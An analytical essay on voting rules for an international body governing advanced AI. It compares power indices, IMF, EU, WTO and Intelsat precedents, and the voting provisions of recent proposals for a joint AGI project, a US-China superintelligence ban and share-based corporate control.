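The regional boundaries also affect the result. Moving Russia from Asia to Europe changes nothing if seats are allocated by number of states, but if they are allocated by population, Europe gains a seat from Asia and the result becomes 8, 2, 1 and 1.

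Population is a poor basis for allocating regional seats when one country dominates its region's population, because the extra seats go mainly to other governments in the region, which may disagree with it. If founders want population to matter, they can allocate regional seats by number of states and weight each council member's vote by population.

### Seats for companies, scientists and civil society

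Private companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity and know the most about the strongest systems. Some people therefore want them on the council, along with scientists and groups that speak for the public. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has given votes to non-government members since 1919. Its governing body has 56 voting members: 28 from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers. The employers' and workers' delegates at its annual conference elect their own representatives, who do not have to vote with their governments.

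Governments have half the votes, so employers and workers together cannot outvote them if all the governments agree. When governments are divided, employers can win against workers with the support of 15 of the 28 governments, and workers can do the same against employers. This balance depends on having two groups with opposing interests, each with national organisations that can choose delegates.

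AI has no such pair. Companies could probably agree on representatives, since only a few are large, but nobody has an obvious right to choose for scientists or civil society. Many of the largest companies are American, so company seats could also give one country several extra voices. A limit on seats per nationality, like the one on the UN's scientific panel, would reduce this problem.

The main objection to seats for companies, scientists and civil society is that they dilute states' accountability. Governments have to carry out the council's decisions, and many answer to voters, while a company answers to its owners and would be voting on its own regulation. Suppose a council of 12 states added three seats for companies and three for scientists and civil society. If all six new members voted together, they would need only four governments to reach a majority of 10 out of 18 votes and outvote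 the other eight.

Supporters can cite some evidence that outside participation helps an organisation's reputation. Forethought summarises a survey in which people working at international organisations considered those organisations more legitimate when non-state groups had access. But they did not associate access with better problem-solving, and access does not have to include a vote.

Giving companies and scientists seats without votes would avoid most of the objection. When the IAEA invited Ghana and Tunisia to join its Board without votes in 1962, some members complained of "second-class membership" because both were states with a claim to equality, which companies don't have. The charter could let companies and scientists speak and submit evidence, require companies to answer the council's questions, and exclude companies from discussions of enforcement against any of them.

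## Setting the decision threshold and finding out who can block

With a base of five votes each, the members of the example body have 44 votes (A), 18 (B), 15 (C), 11 (D), 7 (E) and 5 (F). If a decision needs 51 of the 100 votes, F's five votes give it no influence, because F's support can never turn a losing side into a winning one. If a decision needs 67 votes, F's votes can sometimes decide the result, but A gains a veto. Founders therefore need to choose the threshold and the allocation of votes together.

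### Counting decisive positions

The usual way to check is to calculate the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965. This takes four steps.

1. List every combination of members that could vote in favour. Six members can form 64 combinations, including the one in which nobody does.
2. Add up the votes in each combination and mark the ones that reach the threshold as winning.
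3. Remove one member at a time from each winning combination. If the rest fall short, the member is decisive there.
4. Count each member's decisive positions and divide by the total for all members.

At a threshold of 51, A, E and F win with 56 votes together. Without A they would have 12, and without E they would have 49, so A and E are both decisive. Without F they would still have 51, so F is not decisive.

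| Threshold | Winning combinations | A | B | C | D | E | F | Can A block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 32 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 52 | 30 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 56 | 29 | 27 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 67 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

With a threshold of 51 votes, A has 64% of all decisive positions but 44% of the votes. B has no more influence than E, despite having more than twice as many votes. With a threshold of 67, the members' shares of decisive positions are 46%, 20%, 11%, 11%, 7% and 7%, which are much closer to their shares of the votes.

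Raising the threshold from 51 to 52 gives F some influence. At 56, F has as many decisive positions as at 67. The five members other than A have 56 votes between them, so A gains a veto only when the threshold reaches 57. Founders who want to help F without giving A a veto therefore need a threshold from 52 to 56. A two-thirds rule, which many charters adopt by habit, would give A a veto.

Raising the threshold from 51 to 67 votes lowers A's share of decisive positions, even though it gives A a veto. The higher threshold makes it harder for A to pass its own proposals and easier for it to block other members' proposals, and the index combines both effects in one number. So founders should also list the blocking minorities. At 67 votes, any group with 34 votes can block, and A can do so alone. B and C together have 33, one vote too few, so blocking without A takes at least three members, such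 as B, D and F.

### Luxembourg's powerless vote

When the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, began work in 1958, its smallest member, Luxembourg, had a vote that could not affect the result. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Garcia-Valinas and Zaporozhets (2015) explain in *Key-drivers of EU budget allocation* that all the other members had an even number of votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because even numbers never add up to 11.

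Luxembourg had no influence on these votes until the Community enlarged in 1973, even though it had about 40 times as many votes per inhabitant as West Germany. Measures of disproportionality would have shown it as the most over-represented member.

The founding treaty also contained a second version of the rule, for decisions that did not start with a proposal from the European Commission. Those needed 12 votes from at least four states. The three large members had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth state. Luxembourg could be that state, so the four-state requirement gave its vote some value.

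### A second index

The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another measure in 1954. In their model, members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold gets the credit for passing the proposal. A member's index is the share of possible orders in which that member gets the credit. With six members, there are 720 possible orders.

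For the example body at 51 votes, the Shapley-Shubik index gives A 60% of the voting power, B to E 10% each and F nothing, much like the Banzhaf index. At 67 votes, A has 58% on the Shapley-Shubik index but 46% on the Banzhaf index, so someone arguing that a two-thirds rule restrains A can choose the Banzhaf index, which shows a larger drop in A's power.

The gap between the two indices can be far larger in a worldwide body. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) calculates both for an organisation in which one member has 20% of the votes, 250 small members share the rest equally, and a simple majority decides. The large member has 25% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 99.6% on the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index treats every member's vote as an independent coin toss, so the 250 small votes nearly cancel out and the large member almost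 always decides. This result no longer holds if small members coordinate, as the Group of 77 does at the UN.

Both indices can also change when every existing member keeps the same number of votes. When Greece joined the Community in 1981, Luxembourg kept two votes in a larger total, but its Shapley-Shubik index rose from 1% or less to 3%. Political scientists call this the paradox of new members. Adding a member creates new combinations, and some of them may reach the threshold only with the votes of an old member that was previously superfluous.

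### Where the square-root rule comes from

Penrose derived his square-root rule, which aims to give all citizens equal influence, from the same idea that Banzhaf later used. A citizen's chance of affecting an international decision is the chance that the citizen decides their own government's position and that government decides the international vote.

Suppose that a country has *N* voters and that each of them votes yes or no independently, with equal probability. One citizen decides the national result only if all the others split evenly. For large *N*, the probability of an even split is approximately

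√(2 / (π*N*))

The chance therefore falls with the square root of the population. In F, with 10 million people, it is about 1 in 4,000 if everyone votes. In A, with 1.4 billion, it is about 1 in 47,000, nearly 12 times smaller. To compensate A's citizens, A's government needs nearly 12 times as much power in the international body as F's, although A has 140 times as many people. In general, a government's power should be proportional to √*N*.

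Allocating votes by square root does not guarantee the distribution of voting power that Penrose's result calls for. If the example body gave its members square-root votes and decided by simple majority, A would have 36% of the votes but 42% of the decisive positions. E would have three times as many votes as F but the same number of decisive positions.

The larger weakness is the assumption that citizens vote independently. People in one country share newspapers, employers and laws, and often want the same thing. In studies that Petróczy reviews, the fair weights move from square roots towards population if citizens within a country tend to agree. On one account, when citizens in each country agree completely, population weights produce the most total benefit, while equal votes for every country give individuals the most equal benefit. On AI, a whole country may gain from selling chips or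 lose from having no access to them, so independence is a poor assumption. Square roots may still be a reasonable compromise between states and people, but Penrose's proof does not make them the only fair choice. In 2007 Poland asked the EU to adopt square-root weights for its Council, and the other members refused.

### The IMF's 85% threshold

In the IMF's Board of Governors, where all 191 members vote, ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the weighted votes. The most important decisions, including changes to quotas, need 85%, and only the United States can block those alone. Members raised the threshold from 80% in the 1970s, when the US share was heading below 20%, which preserved the US veto.

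Petróczy calculated every member's Banzhaf index at both thresholds.

| Member | Share of votes | Share of power at 50% | Share of power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Ethiopia | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

At a simple majority, the United States has much more power than its share of the votes, and nearly every other member has slightly less. At 85%, the index gives Germany the same power as the United States, which is misleading because only the United States has a veto. A random combination of members almost never reaches 85%. The few that do usually reach it narrowly and include all the large members, so losing any one of those would put them below the threshold. The index counts how often a member is needed, but doesn't reflect that the others can sometimes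 reach 85% without Germany and never without the United States.

Members without a veto can block a decision together if they hold more than 15% of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India and China together hold only 13.5%. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran, which have joined them in BRICS since 2024, bring the total to 15.7%. A small member's votes may therefore matter most when they complete a blocking minority.

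The IMF could bring members' power closer to their vote shares by changing the decision threshold, without reallocating votes. Petróczy tested each threshold from 50% to 87% and found that the gap is smallest at 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States would have 16.9% of the power, and no member's power would differ from its vote share by more than about 3% in relative terms. Adding one to the square root of the sum of the squared vote shares, then halving the result, gives a similar threshold of 60.9%. But this formula is unreliable for small bodies. With square-root votes in the example body, it gives 74%, a threshold at which F is never decisive.

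A higher threshold also makes decisions harder to pass. At 58%, only 26% of all possible combinations of IMF members could pass a decision, compared with about half at a simple majority. Petróczy's proposal would have this effect on ordinary decisions and reduce US power over them, but it would not change the US veto over quotas and amendments. That veto helped delay a quota reform, agreed in 2010, until 2016.

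Reallocating votes can also have perverse effects. Petróczy cites a 1980 study of the change to the IMF's rules in the 1970s, in which 38 countries were to lose voting weight but gain power on the Banzhaf index. A government that negotiates only over its percentage of votes may therefore misjudge how much power it stands to gain or lose.

### Requiring two majorities at once

Requiring separate majorities of members and of population protects both small and large members. In the EU's Council, most decisions need the support of at least 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. The population requirement keeps small states from outvoting the large ones, and the requirement for states stops a few large states from deciding alone. When the proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of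 states rises to 72%.

The treaty also requires at least four states to oppose a decision before they can block it on population grounds. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's people, well over the 35% that would otherwise be enough to block, but they cannot stop a decision that the other 24 states support.

In the example body, the EU's percentages would require support from four members with 65% of the population. A has 56% of the people, so a proposal would need the support of A and any three others to pass. A would have a veto and 35% of the decisive positions, and each of the other members would have 13%. The population requirement would protect only A, since F, with 10 million people, would have as much power as B, with 450 million.

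A simple way to remove A's veto while keeping the population requirement is to adopt a scaled-down version of the EU's blocking clause, so that a decision fails on population grounds only if at least two members oppose it. The other five could then pass a decision over A's objection, although they have only 44% of the people. A would still have 30% of the decisive positions, and the others would have 14% each. But if the body's purpose is to restrict A's AI companies, A may refuse to join without a veto.

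The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, counts both states and contributions when it votes. If its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating states and of donors who gave 60% of the contributions. This lets either the main donors or the developing countries, which are far more numerous, block a decision. The rule suits a fund better than a regulator, because neither side can do much without the other. Petróczy notes that two researchers proposed a similar rule for the IMF in 2006, requiring both a majority of states and a majority of weighted votes.

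Each additional majority requirement makes proposals harder to pass, since any proposal that meets two requirements would also have met either one alone. In the example body, 16 of the 64 possible combinations of members can pass a proposal under the EU's percentages, compared with 21 under a two-thirds rule. Founders should count the winning combinations before adding a third requirement.

### Consensus at the WTO

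The World Trade Organization (WTO) works by consensus, so any of its 166 members can block a decision. Its founding agreement allows a majority vote when members cannot reach consensus, but they almost never hold one. One exception was the admission of Ecuador in the 1990s (Van den Bossche, 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*).

The rule worked tolerably well while members objected only to protect a vital interest. In 2024, 126 members, 90 of them developing countries, asked the WTO to adopt an agreement on making investment easier. It would have bound only the members that joined it. India blocked it because it objects to deals that only some members negotiate and wants older issues settled first. By the 2026 ministerial conference in Cameroon, support had grown to 129 members and India was the only member opposed, according to The Indian Express' *India & most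 WTO members remain at loggerheads on plurilateral pacts*.

Members have also blocked procedural steps. The United States once stopped a meeting by refusing to adopt the agenda, which prevented Venezuela from getting a panel to examine US trade restrictions. It has also stopped the WTO from appointing judges to its appeal body. In April 2025 Colombia made the 86th proposal to start the appointments, on behalf of 130 members, and the United States blocked it again.

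Nine members, among them Singapore, Switzerland and The Gambia, proposed a "responsible consensus" in 2024. Members would keep the right to object but promise to consider the interests of the whole system, make compromises and argue from evidence. The African group and a wider group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states rejected any conditions on the right to object. They regard consensus as the only protection the smallest and poorest members have against powerful ones. Türkiye pointed out that nobody had explained how the conditions would work. The United States supported the idea and suggested starting with procedural matters, but continued to block the appointment of judges.

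China then suggested duties that members could check. A member that blocks a decision would have to give clear reasons and keep negotiating, and a mediator would step in when an overwhelming majority was in favour. Van den Bossche supports the first two, and would also let members vote when someone misuses consensus to block a procedural decision. This last rule seems the most useful for an AI charter, because a state under inspection could otherwise keep its own case off the agenda or stop the body from appointing inspectors. The charter should list the decisions that consensus does not cover, such as agendas, chairs and staff, before anyone has a reason to block them.

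Some WTO members have gone around the rule instead. In 2026, 66 members with about 70% of world trade began bringing an agreement on electronic commerce into force without the WTO's approval, and named the WTO's director-general as its official keeper. India questioned the legal basis. The United States criticised the director-general for accepting the agreement and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). A deal among willing members can work for trade, but it would be a poor fit for a body that restrains dangerous AI, for the same reason that a free right to leave would be.

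India has since softened its position, proposing safeguards in September 2026 under which the WTO might admit such agreements, according to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). The Financial Express' *Geneva talks hold out promise* reports that negotiators are also discussing opt-outs, abstentions and reservations, which would let a decision go ahead without binding members that oppose it. But Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found little prospect of agreement by late October, and any change to the consensus practice would itself need consensus.

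Some broader evidence suggests that consensus makes organisations less effective. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), in *Who performs better?*, surveyed opinions about 49 international organisations. Respondents thought organisations solved problems better when their secretariats were more autonomous and, according to Forethought's summary, worse when they decided by consensus. The survey measured reputation, which may differ from actual performance. Organisations with hard problems and divided members may also be the ones that choose consensus.

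### Testing the indices in a laboratory

The indices are mathematical, so a drafter needs to know whether they predict who gains from a voting rule in practice. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, tested this with 160 students at the University of Nottingham. Small groups divided 120 points, which the students later exchanged for cash. Anyone could propose a division, and the first proposal with enough votes took effect. Students played ten anonymous rounds with changing partners and roles.

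In each of the three games, one strong player had three votes and two weak players had two each. The games differed in the threshold and in whether there was a fourth player with one vote. The table compares the strong player's predicted points with the average the strong player earned in the last four rounds, after the students had learned the game.

| Votes | Threshold | Points if proportional to votes | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf | Actual |
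|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 5 (strong player has a veto) | 51 | 80 | 72 | 91 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 4 (any two players can win) | 51 | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 5 (no veto) | 45 | 50 | 50 | 69 |

Changing the threshold from four to five nearly doubled the strong player's earnings, although each player kept the same number of votes. The indices predicted the direction of that change, which comparing the players' votes alone would have missed. They also predicted the paradox of new members. When a fourth player joined the game in which any two players could win together, the strong player's average rose from 47 to 69 points.

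The indices were much worse at predicting amounts. Both underestimated the strong player's earnings in all three games. The new player was predicted to earn ten points but received 0.9, because the strong player nearly always made a deal with one of the weak players. In the first round, about a third of groups divided the points equally among all players. By the last four rounds, about nine in ten formed the smallest possible majority and usually left everyone else with nothing.

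At 67 votes, F is decisive in three combinations, but larger members may never need to form them. A floor that gives a small member some calculated voting power may still give it very little influence in negotiations. Unlike anonymous students, governments meet the same partners for decades and care about their reputation, which might make them share more or let them punish small states that vote against their wishes.

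### Voting power and the EU budget

The best-known test outside the laboratory concerns the EU budget. In a 2004 study, the economists Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén compared need and power in the Council as explanations for how much each member state received between 1976 and 2001. They measured need by the size of a country's farm sector and its income, and power by the Shapley-Shubik index. They attributed at least 60% of spending to power, and as much as 90% when they allowed for countries that tended to vote together.

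Garcia-Valinas and Zaporozhets reanalysed the same data with a different measure of power, the nucleolus, which is the division of the budget that minimises the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group of members. In their simplest model, an extra percentage point of power was associated with an extra 0.54 points of budget share when they measured power with the Shapley-Shubik index, but only 0.21 with the nucleolus. Farming mattered more. They concluded that power matters, but less than Kauppi and Widgrén had found. A later version, *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, extended the data to 2012 and reached the same conclusion.

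But the nucleolus is not clearly the better measure. The two models explained about the same share of the variation in budget shares, 88% with the Shapley-Shubik index and 86% with the nucleolus. From 1973 to 1985, the nucleolus assigned no power to Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Ireland, which is hard to believe of countries that bargained successfully over farm spending. The safest reading is that voting power brings money, but the estimated amount depends heavily on how researchers measure power. Large countries also have both more voting power and more farms, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

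### Rare votes and predictable allies

Critics object that formal votes are rare at the IMF and the World Bank, and that the indices treat members' votes as independent and random, which they rarely are. The rarity of votes matters less, because members negotiate with the likely result of a vote in mind. The second objection is more serious, because allies vote together and rivals vote apart, so a member's influence depends on which other members it can join.

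A member's chance of being decisive can change when other members coordinate or oppose each other, even if everyone keeps the same number of votes. In the example body, with a threshold of 67 votes, F has a 9% chance of being decisive if the other five members vote at random. That chance falls to 6% if B and C always vote together, and rises to 13% if C instead always opposes A.

Founders cannot know which alliances will exist in 20 years, so there is a case for judging a voting rule without assuming any. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) propose a minimum standard: at least one member should get its way more than half the time, whatever members turn out to want. Otherwise, every member would do at least as well under a rule that always made the opposite decision. They prove that the only rules certain to meet this standard are weighted majority rules in which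 ties cannot occur.

A two-thirds rule can disappoint every state more often than it satisfies it. Suppose nine states vote on a long series of proposals, five of them support each one, and the five vary so that every state is equally often in favour. Every proposal falls short of the six votes it needs, so each state is disappointed five times out of nine. A high threshold makes sense only if it is worse for a state to have a proposal it opposes pass than to have one it supports blocked, for example because a bad decision would be hard to reverse. That may be true of permission to build a dangerous AI system but is probably not true of an emergency order to stop one, so the same charter could reasonably set a high threshold for granting permission and a low one for ordering a halt.

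## Testing the voting rules proposed for a body that controls advanced AI

Three recent proposals for controlling advanced AI describe their voting rules in enough detail to test. One would have allied countries build the technology together, another would have the United States and China stop anyone from building it, and the third would leave it to companies whose shareholders vote. Under all three, the United States could block most of the decisions that matter to it, while most other governments would have little or no power to block anything.

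### A joint project in which one member has 52%

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries could join later. Members would need the project's permission to train their own very large models.

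Votes would follow equity, the share of the project that each country owns. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train very large models without permission nor attack members. Half of this would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

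Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make or block them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these alone too, as could any four of the other founders together. If countries bought all the equity for sale, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes to reach two thirds. The countries outside the founding group could not block a major decision even together, because they would have 33% of the votes and blocking takes more than a third.

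These figures change if companies buy equity. The draft does not specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If only voting equity counts, every share a company buys increases the American percentage of the votes.

| Who holds the 23% for sale | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100% | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
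| Half countries, half companies | 88.5% | 58.8% | 7.0 points |
| Companies only, or nobody yet | 77% | 67.5% | None |

The last row also describes the project's first day, before it has sold any of this equity. The United States would have two thirds of the votes, and only the founders' separate vote would restrain it. But the draft treaty leaves out the founders' vote and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amendments. On this reading, the United States could amend the treaty alone from the start. To prevent this, the treaty should count all equity, with or without votes, and include the founders' vote.

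The list of major decisions covers which company builds AGI, limits on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, which countries are in good standing, and enforcement. It omits whether to permit a member's own training run above 10²⁷ calculations and whether to change that limit, so the United States could presumably decide both alone. Because enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, the United States could also veto any action against itself.

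The strongest checks on the United States would be physical. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and have the power to destroy its own.

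The author also concedes that the plan under-represents most of the world's people. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. If every country were in good standing, India, the most populous country, would get about 0.9% of the equity from the reserved part, so it would have to buy more to get a seat. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that hold reserved equity without joining might have no votes.

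### Why Intelsat's members accepted unequal votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. According to the paper, the United States could have built a global satellite network alone in the 1960s, but wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It negotiated with a small group of allies and kept the UN out, partly because it expected developing countries to demand equal votes. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for access to the technology, a say in important decisions and a promise to renegotiate later.

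Under the interim agreement of 1964, each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. The annex reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for the United Kingdom, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the quotas add up to 100% only if it is 61%.) Later members could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion as they joined, so new members could never reduce the American quota below 50.6%.

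The governing committee had to seek unanimity first, and it usually reached it. Otherwise, ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes, and 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. If the committee could not agree within 60 days on certain budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite, that margin fell to 8.5 votes. The table applies these rules to the original quotas.

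| Decision | Votes needed out of 100 | Support the US needed | Could the European members block it together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than 50 | None, if enough members attended | No |
| Important | 73.5 | Members with 12.5 votes, some of them European | Yes |
| Certain important decisions after 60 days | 69.5 | Members with 8.5 votes | No |

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so after 60 days the United States could go ahead with their support and no European votes. The United States had insisted on including these three countries as a counterweight to Europe. But once enough new members joined, the three countries' combined votes would fall below 8.5, and the United States would need at least one more supporter.

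Intelsat's formula protects allies more reliably than a fixed two-thirds threshold. To reach two thirds, the United States would have needed only 5.7 percentage points from other members when it held 61% of the votes, but 16 when it held 50.6%. Under the formula, it needed 12.5 points from others for an important decision, whatever its own share.

The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, gave the United States much less power. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) allocated board votes according to each member's use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. The other governors shared any excess equally, which helps small members more than sharing it in proportion to size. If the example body allocated votes by population with the same cap, A would lose 16 percentage points and each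 of the others would gain 3.2, raising F's share from 0.4% to 3.6%.

A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the board's votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. A member with 40% of the votes could therefore block a two-thirds majority, but it needed three allies to stop a decision that all the other governors supported. Each state also had one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. Amendments needed the assembly's approval and then acceptance by either two thirds of the states, if they held two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment.

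The United States could have refused these terms, because the permanent agreement needed acceptance by members with two thirds of the quotas and the interim rules stayed in force until it replaced them. The replacement came three years later than planned. Forethought explains that the United States cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and had expected to lose influence afterwards. The other members ended the American company COMSAT's role as manager and gained more freedom to set up regional satellite systems.

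America's allies have less reason to accept such a bargain over AGI. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could look forward to renegotiating from a stronger position. The American lead in AI computing power, however, has recently been growing. Forethought's draft treaty would be provisional until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. The rules that favour the United States would therefore probably govern the first decisions on deploying AGI, and its allies might have little left to bargain with by the time they renegotiated.

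### A ban controlled by two governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would stop the race to build superintelligence rather than pool countries' efforts to develop it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a limit some models had passed by 2025. It would also restrict research and require monitoring of all but small groups of AI chips.

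An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, which together have just over a fifth of the world's people. The Council's "proactive" decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. Other parties would have to obey the rules but would have no vote, although the Council could invite some of them to join its discussions.

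Whether a veto favors caution depends on the decision. A training run using between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could block it. But either country could also block the Council from tightening the rules. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the training limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

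This matters because AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its level within two years to remain equally strict. The research restrictions they propose should slow this trend. If those restrictions failed, one government's refusal to act would gradually weaken the ban.

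The Council would also approve surprise inspections and decide whether a party had broken the agreement. The draft does not define "proactive", but if the term covers these decisions, the United States and China could each block action against itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by allowing enforcement without a vote. Any party with credible evidence of a violation could take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and the Council would review them afterwards. Small countries would also have this right, but few could use it against the United States or China.

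In the draft, other powerful states, or states with influence over AI development, are expected to join the Council eventually. The draft has no procedure for this, so both initial members would presumably have to agree. If each new member gained a veto, every addition would make decisions harder, which is why the draft favors keeping the number of members small.

Amendments would need only the Council's consensus. Other parties could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore them. Neither government on the Council could weaken the ban alone, but together they could raise the training limit, or even exempt themselves from it, without any other party's consent.

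A dissatisfied country also could not easily leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it worked towards superintelligence. Leaving would therefore give weak members little of the protection that it offers in other organisations. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and face the same threat of force.

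### Votes through shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. He argues that property rights and company law are already well established, whereas a new international organisation could take years to set up.

Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or Class C shares. Founders and other key parties could receive Class C shares. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest were Class A, the Class C shares would carry 91% of the votes.

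Bostrom suggests that any one country could be limited to perhaps 20% of the shares. In the same example, a country that bought 20% of the shares, all of them Class A, would have less than 2% of the votes. A charter would need to limit votes as well as shares, because otherwise a country could control the company with well under 20% of the shares.

The host government would have powers that no shareholder could override. If the company were American, the United States could stop it from selling a product or developing a more advanced model. In return, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign investors to sell. Other governments could regulate the company's products in their own countries and might be able to seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom also describes a system in which countries acting together, but not alone, could shut down the data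 centres if the host broke its promises.

The company's charter would set out how shareholders could change its rules. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, such a change normally requires the board's approval and a majority of the voting power, so holders of Class C shares could protect their privileges. The host government could change the company's legal position through legislation.

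People without savings would have little direct influence, though Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. He argues that wide share ownership would still be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. He estimates that share ownership worldwide would have a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, of 0.90 to 0.92. A project that Americans owned equally would score 0.96. However, this comparison treats shares as votes, and with Class C shares, control could be far more concentrated than ownership.

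Bostrom also considers a "CERN for AGI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, but does not propose voting rules for it. CERN gives each member state one vote, although richer members pay more. If the nine founders in Forethought's proposal each had one vote, five of them could pass a decision against the wishes of the United States, which would have put in most of the money. The other eight founders together would hold 15% of the equity.

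### Control for the leaders or a say for the excluded

Forethought argues for American control on the grounds that the United States would not join on weaker terms. Without a joint project, it argues, the United States or its companies would most likely build AGI anyway, leaving other countries with even less influence. Intelsat's history partly supports this argument. The United States joined with 61% of the votes, but it stayed after its votes were capped at 40%.

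The main objection is that countries without a real say will build their own systems. The Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik in 1971 as a rival to Intelsat, and its founding agreement cites the sovereignty and equality of states. Intersputnik remained small, but the Soviet Union was well behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international network. China is a much stronger competitor in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

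To encourage cooperation, Forethought proposes giving countries in good standing a share of the profits, cheap access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused to cooperate would lose all AI-related trade. But the promise is weak because enforcing the agreement would be a major decision, which the United States could veto.

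Bostrom accepts that China might run its own project even if it owned a large part of an American company, since the United States could still stop the company from selling its best products abroad. But he argues that China would have even more reason to race against a purely American project. Owning shares might make China's own project smaller or less urgent, though he does not expect it to end the project at present.

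Scher and colleagues would instead give China a veto, and they expect the United States and China to persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. This deals with the most capable rival but leaves the same problem with smaller states. They admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Smaller states would have more reason to comply willingly if the United States and China could not change the rules without them.

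America's allies may also be able to bargain for more than Forethought's plan gives them. Forethought notes that the United States depends on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories, whereas it did not need its allies' technology to build satellites. In the 1960s the European governments negotiated as a bloc to increase their bargaining power, and the countries that control today's chip supply chain could do the same.

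The United States could still block any major decision if it gave 12 percentage points of its voting share to the other founders and kept 40%. It would need support from others to pass ordinary decisions and could be outvoted on some of them, so it would probably insist on classifying more decisions as major.

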